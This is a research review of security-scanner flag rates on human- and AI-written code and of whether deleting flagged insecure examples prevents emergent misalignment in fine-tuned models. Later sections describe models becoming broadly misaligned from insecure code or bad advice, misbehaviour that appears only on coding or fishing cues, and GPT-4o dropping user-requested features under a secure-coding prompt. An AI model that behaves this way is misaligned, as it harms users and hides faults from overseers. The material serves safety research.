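A developer who rejects datasets for raising too many flags needs to know how many flags ordinary code raises. Published flag rates range from about 1% of short Python functions on GitHub to about 75% of the programs that models write for risky tasks. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the programmer asked for, how much code counts as one item, and which findings count. Many of the flags on ordinary code identify real flaws.

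### Code that people wrote

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code for training models. Semgrep reported at least one problem in 219,723 of them (4.98%).

Most of those problems have nothing to do with security. The scan used 686 rules in six categories, and just over half the findings were lapses from good practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding. Security accounted for 20%. The paper describes this as 20% of the functions that had a problem, which would be about 44,000 functions, or 1.0% of the collection. But many functions had several problems, and the shares for the six categories still add up to roughly 100%, so they are probably shares of the 310,051 findings. In that case, as many as 62,000 functions (1.4%) could have a security finding.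 The rate is low even though 582 of the 686 rules concern security.

About a quarter of the security findings involved unsafe loading of serialized data. The other common types were SQL injection, command injection, weak cryptography and `eval` calls that can run an attacker's code. The same types turn up in most collections of insecure Python, so the mix of findings may not distinguish a suspicious dataset from an ordinary one.

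The researchers probably lowered the rate somewhat by keeping only functions with a written description of at least ten words and dropping tests and long functions. They also scanned each function without the rest of its file, which hides imports and web requests from the rules. Fine-tuning examples often have the same limits, so the figure is a reasonable starting point for short answers to everyday requests. Semgrep would raise roughly 60 to 85 flags in a set of 6,000 such answers.

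In *Taught by the Flawed*, Bandit flagged about 6% of ordinary Python functions, several times Semgrep's rate. Some of Bandit's low-severity tests match common code such as `assert` statements and calls to ordinary random number generators, which may explain much of the difference.

The rate is much higher for whole files. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* used the scanners Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk on the Py150k collection, and at least one of them flagged 18.6% of the files (26,147 of 140,668). The paper also says that 76.35% of files passed, but that percentage is based on a larger total, which includes 9,332 files that the researchers had already discarded, mostly because they were too short or didn't parse.

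### Code that models wrote

The best-known vulnerability rate for AI-written code comes from a 2021 study in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios chosen for their security risks. According to *SecDrift*, about 40% of Copilot's top suggestions were vulnerable, with rates from 15% for SQL injection to 67% for path traversal. Later papers sometimes omit that the scenarios were chosen for risk. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, for example, gives 40% as the vulnerable share of all code generated by Copilot. The model behind Copilot has changed many times since the study, so the number is now mainly of historical interest.

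Another common figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, which found that 45% of AI-written samples failed its security tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites this figure secondhand from an article by Wessling, along with the claim that newer and larger models did no better. Veracode has a commercial interest in a high number. The figure may still be right, but it is a poor baseline without details of the tasks and rules used to produce it.

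#### Public repositories

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and scanned them with CodeQL. CodeQL reported a finding with a CWE number in 861 of the 7,117 files (12.1%).

That average covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In Python, CodeQL flagged 16.2% of the ChatGPT files and 18.5% of the Copilot files, compared with 9% or less in the other two languages. The Python rates are close to the 18.6% for human-written code in Py150k, but the two studies used different scanners, so comparing their rates can't show whether the AI tools wrote safer or less safe code than people do.

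The Python rates also count code-quality problems as well as security flaws, because Schreiber and Tippe used a set of queries that covers both. Some quality problems have CWE numbers, such as failing to close a file (CWE-772), which was one of the five most common findings in ChatGPT's Python. People may also have written some of the code, since the researchers treated everything after the comment crediting the AI as AI-written, and the first finding typically came 43 lines below that comment.

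The paper's figures for lines of code per finding are best ignored, because they don't match its totals. It gives 1,739 lines for Copilot's Python and 399 for ChatGPT's, which would mean Copilot's code had far fewer findings per line. Dividing the totals gives about 163 and 229, so Copilot's code had more.

#### Commits by coding agents

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked on public projects with coding agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run commands by themselves. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new security findings in the files it changed.

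Semgrep reported 0.47 new findings per 1,000 added lines where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 0.15 where the developer and the agent both wrote code, and 0.12 where the developer wrote all of it. At these rates, 6,000 answers of 20 lines each would have about 56 findings if the agent wrote them and 14 if developers did.

The fourfold gap may not reflect a difference in skill. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so the agent-written commits must have contained only about 5% of the lines or fewer, although they came from 41% of the sessions. Some human-only commits must therefore have been very large, and they may include data files or copied libraries, which would dilute the human rate. Developers also choose which jobs to hand over entirely to agents, and those may be riskier, such as building a new web application.

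#### Matched functions

Comparing people and models on the same tasks is fairer. While studying a different question, Improta and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, write 551,641 functions from descriptions of human-written ones. Before any further training, the model's functions had about 5,150 security findings, so Semgrep flagged at most 0.9% of them. The model did no worse than the human programmers by this measure, though 15% of its functions didn't parse.

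Some of the same researchers later ran a larger comparison and found the opposite for Python. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C with versions written by models from three families. The models' functions were only about half as long, which gave the scanner less code to flag. They still had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory errors in C. This result deserves more weight because it covers several models.

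The researchers also built a benchmark from the tasks most prone to problems. On 600 of those tasks, Semgrep flagged security issues in about a third of the functions written by Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic. A strong recent model can therefore have a high flag rate on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

#### Programs written for security tests

*SecDrift* gave six models nine security-sensitive tasks and many rewordings of them. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 515 of the 4,152 Python programs the models wrote, or 12.4%. Placing a task in a hospital or a nuclear plant made no clear difference to the flag rate. The rate varied a little more between models, from 11.6% to 16.1% for the five that always produced code. The sixth, DeepSeek R1, had a rate of 1.8%, but it wrote code for only 43% of the prompts.

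Surikov found much higher rates in code from four Claude models. Each model wrote programs for the same 26 prompts from LLMSecEval in 20 runs. CodeQL or Bandit flagged 46% of the first drafts by Opus 4.8, 53% by Sonnet 4.6, 65% by Sonnet 5 and 69% by Haiku 4.5. Surikov chose the weakness types partly because the scanners cover them, which raises all four rates.

Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*. They took the 424 tasks behind the CyberNative programs that Pourleyli's group also used for exploit tests, and gave them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the prompt asked for tidy, well-documented code, Bandit or CodeQL flagged about 76% of GPT-4o's programs and 75% of Llama's. Nearly all the flags came from Bandit, which flagged 289 of GPT-4o's 380 programs. CodeQL seems to have added only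 one more.

Telling GPT-4o to follow well-known secure coding guidelines made little difference, and the scanners still flagged 73% of its programs. Some tasks explicitly ask for a dangerous function such as `eval`, so a model can avoid a flag on those tasks only by not doing what the task asks. In a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o removed or replaced something the user had asked for in 9 cases under the secure-coding prompt, compared with 3 under the plain prompt.

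### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main measurements side by side. The rate for human functions is the range calculated above.

| Code | Source | Scanner | Item | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from GitHub | Improta, Tufano and colleagues | Semgrep | Function | 1.0–1.4% |
| Human, from GitHub | *A Systematic Evaluation* | Bandit, Semgrep or Snyk | File | 18.6% |
| AI-credited Python on GitHub | Schreiber and Tippe | CodeQL | File | 16–19% |
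| Six models, nine risky tasks | *SecDrift* | Bandit or Semgrep | Program | 12.4% |
| Four Claude models, 26 risky tasks | Surikov | CodeQL or Bandit | Program | 46–69% |
| Two models, 424 risky tasks | Urmi and colleagues | Bandit or CodeQL | Program | 65–76% |

#### The request

*SecDrift* provides the clearest evidence that the flag rate depends on what the models are asked to write, because it used the same models and scanners for every task. Of the 515 flagged programs, 410 came from one task, loading serialized data. Each task had about 460 programs, so the scanners flagged roughly 90% of the programs for that task, compared with about 14% for a task that runs system commands, 9% for one that opens files and none for the other six. The 12.4% average across the nine tasks therefore comes mostly from the serialized-data task, and would fall to about 3% without it.

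Two of the researchers read 90 programs from the six tasks without flags and judged 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that built web pages from user input. If that sample is typical, the scanners missed about 740 vulnerable programs across the six tasks, and recall was at most about 41%, even if all 515 flags were correct. A low flag rate on web-page tasks would therefore be very weak evidence that the code was secure.

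Urmi and colleagues also read programs that had passed both scanners. They found SQL queries that a user could control, programs that could exhaust a machine's memory, and interactive Python consoles that let a user run any code without a call to `eval`.

#### Functions and files

A larger item gives a scanner more chances to find something. Suppose Semgrep flags 1% of functions and flags fall at random. A file with 20 functions would then have an 18% chance of at least one flag, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$. That is close to the rate for Py150k. The match is partly luck, because the Py150k study used more scanners and real flags tend to cluster in the same files, but it shows how similar code could produce rates of 1% and 18%.

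Anyone comparing a set of short answers with published rates should therefore use rates for functions or short programs, or compare findings per 1,000 lines.

#### Which findings count

In Schreiber and Tippe's study, the share of files flagged by the same CodeQL scan depends on which findings count. CodeQL reported something in 46.4% of files. Excluding recommendations, which mostly concerned unused code, lowers that to about 21%, and counting only findings with a CWE number gives the headline figure of 12.1%.

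#### The history of the code

Code that has already gone through a scanner raises fewer flags. Surikov had the Claude models revise their drafts once, using the scanner reports and a second model's criticism. Afterwards, CodeQL or Bandit flagged 25% to 35% of the programs, about half the original rate. In 15% to 22% of cases, the revision introduced a type of finding that the first draft didn't have.

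An agent's output also depends on the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in C and C++ projects where similar code elsewhere was either secure or insecure. The rate at which agents wrote secure code was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. In new web applications, where the surrounding programs were unrelated to the task, insecure surrounding programs lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 points compared with an empty repository.

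Sun and colleagues tested the code with exploits, so these figures aren't scanner flag rates. But the result suggests that the same flaw could appear repeatedly in a dataset without anybody planting it, if all the examples came from agents working in one badly written project.

### Wrong findings in real projects

A flag rate doesn't show how many flags are mistakes. To find out, somebody has to read the code behind each finding.

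In *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, Shen, Pillai and colleagues (2025) tested CodeQL on 258 popular open-source projects for embedded systems, the small computers inside devices such as cars and medical equipment. Most of this software is in C or C++. Two analysts spent a month checking every finding in 123 of the projects and judged 538 of the 1,577 findings (34%) to be wrong.

The researchers got this result with a tuned version of CodeQL. They had dropped nine queries that didn't suit embedded software and rewritten three others. The unmodified tool would presumably have done worse.

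A few rules caused most of the false alarms. About 60% of the rules produced none, and 10% produced only false alarms. One rule that is often wrong warns about `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Programmers often make the copy safe by measuring the text first and reserving enough memory, but the rule flags it anyway. Another rule warns about variables that may have no value. It raises false alarms by including paths through the program that can never occur, because CodeQL doesn't track which conditions must hold together.

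The share of wrong findings also depends heavily on which projects the analysts check. In an earlier check on the same collection, Shen and colleagues looked only at projects with fewer than 20 warnings and found that 154 of 160 CodeQL findings were correct, an error rate of 4% rather than 34%. Projects with many warnings probably contain a coding pattern that one rule repeatedly flags by mistake.

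The analysts' judgments seem sound, since the projects' developers confirmed 376 of the 586 defects the researchers reported to them. The rest include reports that nobody answered, so they aren't evidence of further false alarms.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues found far fewer mistakes in Semgrep's output. Two of the researchers checked 400 random findings from their study and judged 391 (97.75%) correct. If the sample matched the full set of findings, about 80 of the 400 were about security. Even if all nine wrong findings were in that group, the error rate for security findings would be about 11%.

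The gap between 11% or less and 34% is partly due to what the rules check. A Semgrep rule that flags files opened without a stated encoding can hardly be wrong, because the line of code shows whether an encoding is given. CodeQL's rule about missing values has to predict how the program behaves when it runs, which is much easier to get wrong.

A warning can also be correct when the code it flags is harmless. In one example from the Semgrep study, a model-written function uses MD5, an old hashing method, to turn a vehicle listing's ID into a code. Semgrep flags the function because MD5 isn't suitable for cryptographic signatures, but the function creates a column in a table, and nothing suggests that anyone will use it as a signature. Reviewers who check whether the code matches the rule would call the warning correct, but those who check whether the code is insecure might not.

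### The difference between wrong findings and a false-positive rate

Shen and colleagues' 34% is the share of findings that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision when precision counts findings rather than examples. They call it a false-positive rate, as many papers on scanners do, but here that term means the share of safe code that a scanner flags.

The share of safe code that a scanner flags can be very different from the share of its flags that are wrong, because the second also depends on how common insecure code is. The hypothetical scanner described at the start flags only 10% of safe code, yet 60% of its flags are wrong.

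Semgrep flagged at most 1.4% of the human functions for security, and reviewers using a lenient standard judged at most about 11% of those findings wrong. It therefore wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of all the functions, far below the 4% for ordinary safe code in Improta's planted sets and the 22% for safe twins. Most functions on GitHub never touch a database, a password or a system command, so they contain nothing for a scanner to flag by mistake.

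Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from the 34% for the embedded projects, because the paper doesn't include the number of safe functions the scanner passed. The rate could also depend on whether each item judged is a function or a whole project. About 60% of the projects had at least one false alarm, so judging whole projects would produce a high error rate from the same findings.

A developer who only wants to accept or reject a whole dataset just needs to know how often the scanner flags ordinary code, not whether those flags are right.

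#### Detection rates without an independent check

Some reported detection rates have a related problem because they are measured against the scanners' own findings. In the Py150k study, a file counted as secure if Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk all passed it, and no one looked for flaws that all three missed. A detection rate for Bandit on that collection can therefore only be a share of what the three tools found together.

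Suppose Bandit reported 70 of the 100 problems that the three tools found between them. If the files contained another 100 problems that none of the tools found, Bandit's recall would be 35% rather than 70%. Scanners that share many rules tend to miss the same problems, so the error in estimated recall could be large.

Human review in the study doesn't solve this. Three security experts reviewed 17,907 files that the scanners had flagged and automatic fixes hadn't repaired, but they didn't search the files that had passed. They finished in three weeks, so if they divided the work equally, each handled about 400 files per working day, or little more than a minute per file. That is enough time to deal with an obvious warning but hardly enough to decide whether an attacker could exploit the flagged code.

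### Reducing false alarms

The easiest remedy is to turn off rules whose findings are mostly wrong. In the embedded projects, 20% of the rules caused more than 60% of the false alarms, so a developer could remove most false alarms by checking a few dozen findings per rule and dropping the least accurate rules.

A rule can be useless for one collection of code and essential for another. One of the nine queries that Shen and colleagues dropped detects the creation of files that anyone can change. They judged it inapplicable to embedded software, which was probably sensible for devices with a single program and no user accounts. But the closest equivalent in Python detects the `chmod 777` flaw, which may appear in a sixth of the insecure set. A developer who copied the researchers' choices would therefore drop what may be the most useful rule for that data.

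Rewriting a rule is slower but can keep more of its true findings. C programmers often write `(void) x;` to show that a variable is unused on purpose, and CodeQL used to flag this as using a variable with no value. Shen and colleagues changed the query to ignore such lines, and CodeQL's maintainers adopted the change. The researchers didn't propose their other two changes to the maintainers because these might hide real defects in ordinary software.

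A language model can also serve as a second filter by checking whether each of the scanner's flags is correct. Surikov describes one such system, SAST-Genius by Agrawal and Ahi, which gives the model the surrounding code and the path the data takes. The system removed 91% of the false positives.

That number means little without the share of true findings that the model also rejected, which Surikov doesn't give. A model that rejected every finding would remove 100% of the false positives. The invented scanner from the start made 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. Removing 91% of the wrong flags would leave about 8. If the model kept all 60 correct flags, precision would rise from 40% to 88%. If it kept only 30, precision would still be 79%, but recall would fall from 60% to 30%.

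For a developer who is deleting flagged examples, the second outcome could be worse than using no second filter, because 70 of the 100 insecure examples would stay in the training set instead of 40. A second filter also can't recover anything the scanner missed, because it receives only flagged code. Before using one, a developer should run it on examples with known labels and count the correct flags it rejects. The test should include short answers without their surrounding program, where the model can't trace the data and may have to guess.

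## Whether deleting flagged code removes the cause of misalignment

Deleting flagged examples would prevent emergent misalignment only if those examples cause it, or if too few of the others remain to cause it. Nobody appears to have tested this by taking a dataset that induces emergent misalignment, removing the examples a scanner flags, and training a model on the rest. Related experiments suggest that deletion changes the code a model writes, but that a filter might have to catch nearly every bad example to change how the model behaves outside of coding.

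### Retraining on scanned code

Improta and colleagues scanned 4.4 million Python functions with Semgrep, which flagged 4.98% of them. To test the effect of deleting the flagged functions, they first fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on the whole collection. Then they removed the flagged functions and another 37,253 that didn't parse, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the rest. Both models wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions.

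| | Trained on everything | Trained on the cleaned set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a finding | 5.85% | 2.16% | −63% |
| All findings | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |
| Security findings (derived) | about 5,030 | about 2,760 | −45% |
| Functions that don't parse | 7.13% | 6.68% | −6% |

Cleaning the data barely reduced coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the first model solved 51% and the second 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

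Security findings fell less than findings overall. About two-thirds of the total drop came from maintainability problems, such as a method call without its parentheses. The second model's code had roughly 2,760 security findings even though Semgrep had found none in its fine-tuning data. The model presumably learned those patterns in its original training on 2 trillion tokens, which filtering the fine-tuning data cannot undo.

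The experiment used Semgrep both to select the functions to delete and to score the result. It therefore shows that a model trained without certain patterns writes them less often, but not that its code is safer in ways that no rule covers. For example, the second model used SHA-256 instead of MD5 for the vehicle listing's ID, which avoids a flag, but the MD5 version was probably harmless. In tests by Lunghi's group, Semgrep-guided programs also improved much more on the scanners' measure than on an independent one.

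A different scanner might have given a different result. In one comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, CodeQL gave a security score of 0.99, Bandit gave 0.75, and a third scanner, Bearer, gave 0.65. The scanners also gave conflicting results on whether PromSec, a technique for generating safer code, had improved on the original model.

Improta and colleagues didn't test for misalignment. They would probably have found none in either model, because at most 1.4% of the original functions had a security finding, and the clearest cases of misalignment from insecure code are in models more than a hundred times the size of theirs.

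### The same flaws with a different request

Anyone who filters on code alone is assuming that the code causes the misalignment. The educational set is evidence against this. It has the same answers as the insecure set, but the user asks for insecure code, and it caused no broad misalignment in the original study. The flaws can't be the whole cause, because it also matters whether the user asked for them.

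*Inoculation Prompting* offers the explanation that training changes a model more when the data is surprising. A general shift toward malice would explain why an assistant inserts a vulnerability that nobody requested, but no such shift is needed to explain one that the user asked for.

The researchers tested this by adding different instructions to the insecure set. An instruction that described a habit of writing code with subtle errors reduced misalignment, as the malicious-assistant instruction had. Another with almost the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not reduce it. The code was identical in every version, so a scanner couldn't have told them apart.

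The same researchers also trained a model on harmless answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became broadly misaligned. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect. A dataset can therefore cause misalignment even if it contains nothing a security scanner could reasonably flag.

Later evidence suggests the educational set is less safe than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found a 7.1% misalignment rate in GPT-4.1 trained on this set when questions mentioned preparing class materials. Models trained on the secure set stayed near zero on the same questions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

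In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.75% to 5.25% for the insecure set and zero for the model without fine-tuning. The educational rate was higher in all six matched comparisons (three seeds, each at two points in training), but the margins of error are wide and overlap. The educational models' answers were also less coherent, so part of the difference may come from general damage to the model.

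The flaws probably do some harm in at least some models, even when the user asks for insecure code. Flags on openly requested insecure code are therefore less of a false alarm than the original study suggested. But the number of flags is still a poor measure of how much misalignment a dataset will cause, because changing only the requests can remove most of the visible effect.

These results also suggest that, instead of deleting flagged examples, a developer could add an instruction to them that explains the flaw. In a simpler experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, a model was trained on a mix of Spanish and French answers, with an instruction to speak Spanish added only to the Spanish half. After training, the model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. The method would do nothing about insecure examples that the scanner missed. Dubiński and colleagues also found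 that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with such an instruction still gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking".

### Subtle and obvious errors

Scanners find flaws with recognizable patterns, so deleting flagged code would leave a larger share of flaws that are harder to recognize. Whether the remaining code is less harmful as training data depends partly on whether obvious errors do more damage than subtle ones. The evidence on this comes from advice rather than code.

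Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and mistakes that were harder to notice. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more misalignment on average than the obviously wrong ones.

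The scoring may explain part of that gap. The grader treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave absurd answers more often, so some of their bad behavior may not have counted.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) also gives weak evidence of the opposite effect. It estimates how much each example in three of these datasets (cars, careers and education) contributed to misalignment, and uses a language model to rate the examples on qualities such as subtlety. The more influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was moderate. Selecting training data by those ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by estimated influence.

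The two findings are compatible because one compares whole datasets and the other compares examples within a dataset, and both effects are modest. Wang and colleagues didn't divide the insecure code into subtle and obvious flaws, so neither finding shows whether an unrequested `chmod 777` does more damage than an unescaped dot. The findings therefore don't justify assuming that the flaws a scanner misses are harmless.

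### How much bad data is enough

Paulo and colleagues also retrained models on parts of the advice datasets. Their main results come from training OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on bad career advice. They ran each filtering experiment 12 times with different starting points and data orders.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| A random 80% | about 45% |
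| 80%, without the most influential | about 40% |
| 80%, without the least influential | almost 55% |
| A random 5% | about the same as the full set |
| The most influential 5% | up to 60% |
| The least influential 5% | about 20% |

A random 5% of the data is only 295 examples. A scanner with 90% recall would leave about twice as many in a wholly bad dataset of this size. The best recall that any of the three scanners reached against human labels was 62%, which would leave more than a third of the bad examples. Training on 1% of the data did not cause much misalignment, so there is a threshold, but it is far below the amount current scanners would leave. The threshold may be higher for insecure code, which causes less misalignment than bad advice.

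The same experiments also tested WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful requests and answers. It judges content, which is closer to what a scanner does. WildGuard rated every bad-advice example as unsafe, but removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In a set that was half good advice, it identified the bad half almost perfectly and more accurately than the influence estimates did, yet filtering by influence worked at least as well. High recall and precision therefore don't guarantee that a filter removes the examples with the most effect.

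The closest evidence for insecure code comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed it with ordinary chat data. They asked the usual questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

| Insecure share of the mix | GPT-4o, with coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data from 90% to 20% lowers GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Without the coding instruction, GPT-4o's rate stayed near zero and GPT-4.1's never exceeded 2.1% in any mix with up to 90% insecure code. A developer who filtered such a mix and then asked only the usual questions, without that instruction, could easily conclude that the filter had worked, even though a model trained on the unfiltered mix would have done nearly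 as well.

Chat data is easy to tell apart from code, so Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset of 6,000 recipes in which the good and bad examples look alike. In one version, 20% of the recipes are fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest are ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this version gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

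A scanner could create a similar pattern by accident. If it removed the SQL injections from a mixed dataset but left code with missing login checks, the remaining insecure examples would mostly involve user accounts. The model might then misbehave mainly in conversations about user accounts, though nobody has tested this.

### Separating examples by gradient

Reddy and colleagues scored each example in the insecure and secure sets by its gradient, the direction in which training on that example would adjust the model's parameters, rather than by how bad the example looked. The score is the average similarity between the example's gradient and those of harmful answers that the misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. To save time, they used gradients from only the last four blocks of the network.

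They measure the separation with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. The earlier figures of 86.5% for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen are AUCs of 0.865 and 0.604. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and an AUC below 0.5 means the secure examples tend to score higher.

A scanner's yes-or-no flags have an AUC too, if a tie counts as half. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

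$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

Bandit has 62% recall and a 14% false-positive rate against human labels, which gives an AUC of 0.74. Semgrep flags 62% of planted answers and 22% of safe twins, which gives an AUC of 0.70. The comparison is loose because these figures come from different code, but the gradient method doesn't clearly beat a scanner in both models.

It also needs a model that is already misaligned:

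| Model | Before insecure-code training | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

A gradient depends on the model's current parameters. In the original models, learning to write insecure code and learning to give harmful answers apparently required unrelated changes. Training on the insecure code made those changes more similar, most clearly in Mistral. The method can also fail badly. When Reddy and colleagues combined Qwen's gradients with Mistral's harmful answers (last column), the secure examples scored higher than the insecure ones three-quarters of the time, so deleting the top-scoring examples would have removed mostly secure code.

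A developer therefore can't use this method to screen code before any training. They could train a trial copy, score the data with it, delete the worst examples and train again. But if the trial copy visibly misbehaves, they already have good reason to reject the whole dataset, so the gradients would mainly help someone who wants to keep part of it.

Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, but didn't retrain on a filtered version of the code. They deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. An automated attack then got harmful answers from a small Qwen model 37% of the time, down from 47.7%. When a language model chose the 20% to delete by judging the text, the rate was 47.3%. With a small Llama model, deleting 20% by gradient lowered the rate from 38% to 30%, but when 40% was deleted, the rate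 was 39%.

This test measures resistance to attack rather than emergent misalignment. The gradients also came from an ordinary model never trained on insecure code, so a misaligned model may be needed only for the indirect link between code and harmful conversation.

Filtering examples by their content also had little effect in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which filtered ordinary training data before fine-tuning. In one test with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.13 with no filtering, by 0.12 when a classifier filtered the data, and by 0.21 when the researchers deleted half the data at random. Deletion can evidently change a model for reasons unrelated to which examples are removed, so a filter needs to be compared with random deletion as well as with no deletion.

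### The experiment nobody has published

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a scanner test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on coding answers, half insecure and half secure, and ranked the examples by how much each appeared to contribute to an "evil" trait. When they deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, its score for the trait fell.

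There was little misalignment to reduce, however. After training on the full set, the model scored only about 1 on a scale of 100, and a Llama model trained on the same code showed no misalignment. In the opposite test, a model trained on only the highest-ranked examples scored roughly ten times as high as one trained on the full set. Part of that increase may come from leaving out the secure half of the set.

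Scanners would suit this dataset well. One insecure answer adds a page that runs any command a visitor sends, and another builds an SQL query directly from form fields. Bandit has rules for both patterns, and every example is already labeled.

A useful experiment would need a larger model, since Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code in only two of twelve open models. It would also need to control for training length, because misalignment appeared late in their runs of about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed aligned until step 8, by which point it had learned at least 93% of the coding task, and one run of Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24. If a filter deleted half the examples, a single pass through the rest would take about 20 steps, and the Qwen model might stay aligned only because training ended sooner. Repeating the remaining examples would keep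 the number of steps equal. Paulo and colleagues did this with the advice data and saw almost no difference in their filtering results, but code may behave differently.

The comparison should therefore include the unflagged remainder, a random remainder of the same size and a secure set, with several seeds for each and equal training. It should also include test questions with coding cues. The results could mean quite different things:

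| Result for the unflagged remainder | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| As misaligned as the random remainder | The flags don't identify the examples that matter most. Deleting them has no advantage over random deletion, though the total could still help a developer reject the dataset. |
| Less misaligned than the random remainder | The flagged examples do more than their share of the harm, and deleting them helps. |
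| More misaligned than the random remainder | The scanner removed the weaker examples, as in the advice test that deleted the least influential 20%. |
| Aligned on the usual questions but not with coding cues | Deletion has hidden the problem. |
| Aligned throughout, like the random remainder | A smaller dataset was enough to prevent misalignment, and the choice of examples made no difference. |

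Deleting flagged code from the original insecure set would probably not prevent misalignment, because the many examples left would all still be insecure. The effect is harder to predict for a set that mixes insecure and secure answers. Deletion would lower both the number of insecure examples and their share of the data, and no experiment has measured how much each matters when the rest of the data is secure code for similar tasks.

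## A worked screen of 6,000 insecure examples

Published recall and false-positive rates allow a rough estimate of how much insecure code a scanner would leave in a training set. The estimate below is only an illustration, because the rates come from other code. It assumes 100,000 coding examples, of which 6,000 are insecure (the size of the insecure set) and 94,000 are safe.

The answer depends mostly on which published rates apply, so the calculation uses three very different pairs:

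- **Planted set:** Semgrep flagged 62% of the insecure answers and 4% of the safe ones in the version of Improta's data with 240 planted answers.
- **SecEvalPlus:** Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 4.2% of DeepSeek's insecure programs and 2.3% of its safe ones in the tests by Lunghi and colleagues.
- **RiskyPy:** in the same tests, the two scanners flagged 93.8% of DeepSeek's insecure programs and 86% of its safe ones.

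### Deleting the flagged examples

The precision figures below use the earlier formula, $rp / (rp + f(1-p))$, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a prevalence $p$ of 6%.

| Rates | Insecure examples left | Safe examples lost | Precision | Insecure share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted set | 2,280 | 3,700 | 50% | 2.5% |
| SecEvalPlus | 5,750 | 2,100 | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| RiskyPy | 375 | 81,000 | 6.5% | 2.8% |

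At the planted-set rates, the filter removes more than half of the insecure examples and loses about one safe example for each one removed, but it has almost no effect at the SecEvalPlus rates.

With the RiskyPy rates, the screen leaves the fewest insecure examples but also deletes 86% of the safe code. The remaining data is therefore 2.8% insecure, a slightly higher share than with the planted-set rates. Deleting the same number of examples at random would leave about 810 insecure ones, so the flags help, but few developers would give up 81,000 safe examples for that improvement.

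Writing the formula as odds shows why SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy give such similar precision despite their very different recall:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Only the ratio of $r$ to $f$ matters, so a scanner that flags nearly everything can be as uninformative as one that flags almost nothing. The ratio is about 16 for the planted set, 1.8 for SecEvalPlus and 1.1 for RiskyPy.

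The published precision figures are much higher (75% on SecEvalPlus, 48% on RiskyPy and 80% for the planted set) because insecure code was far more common in those tests.

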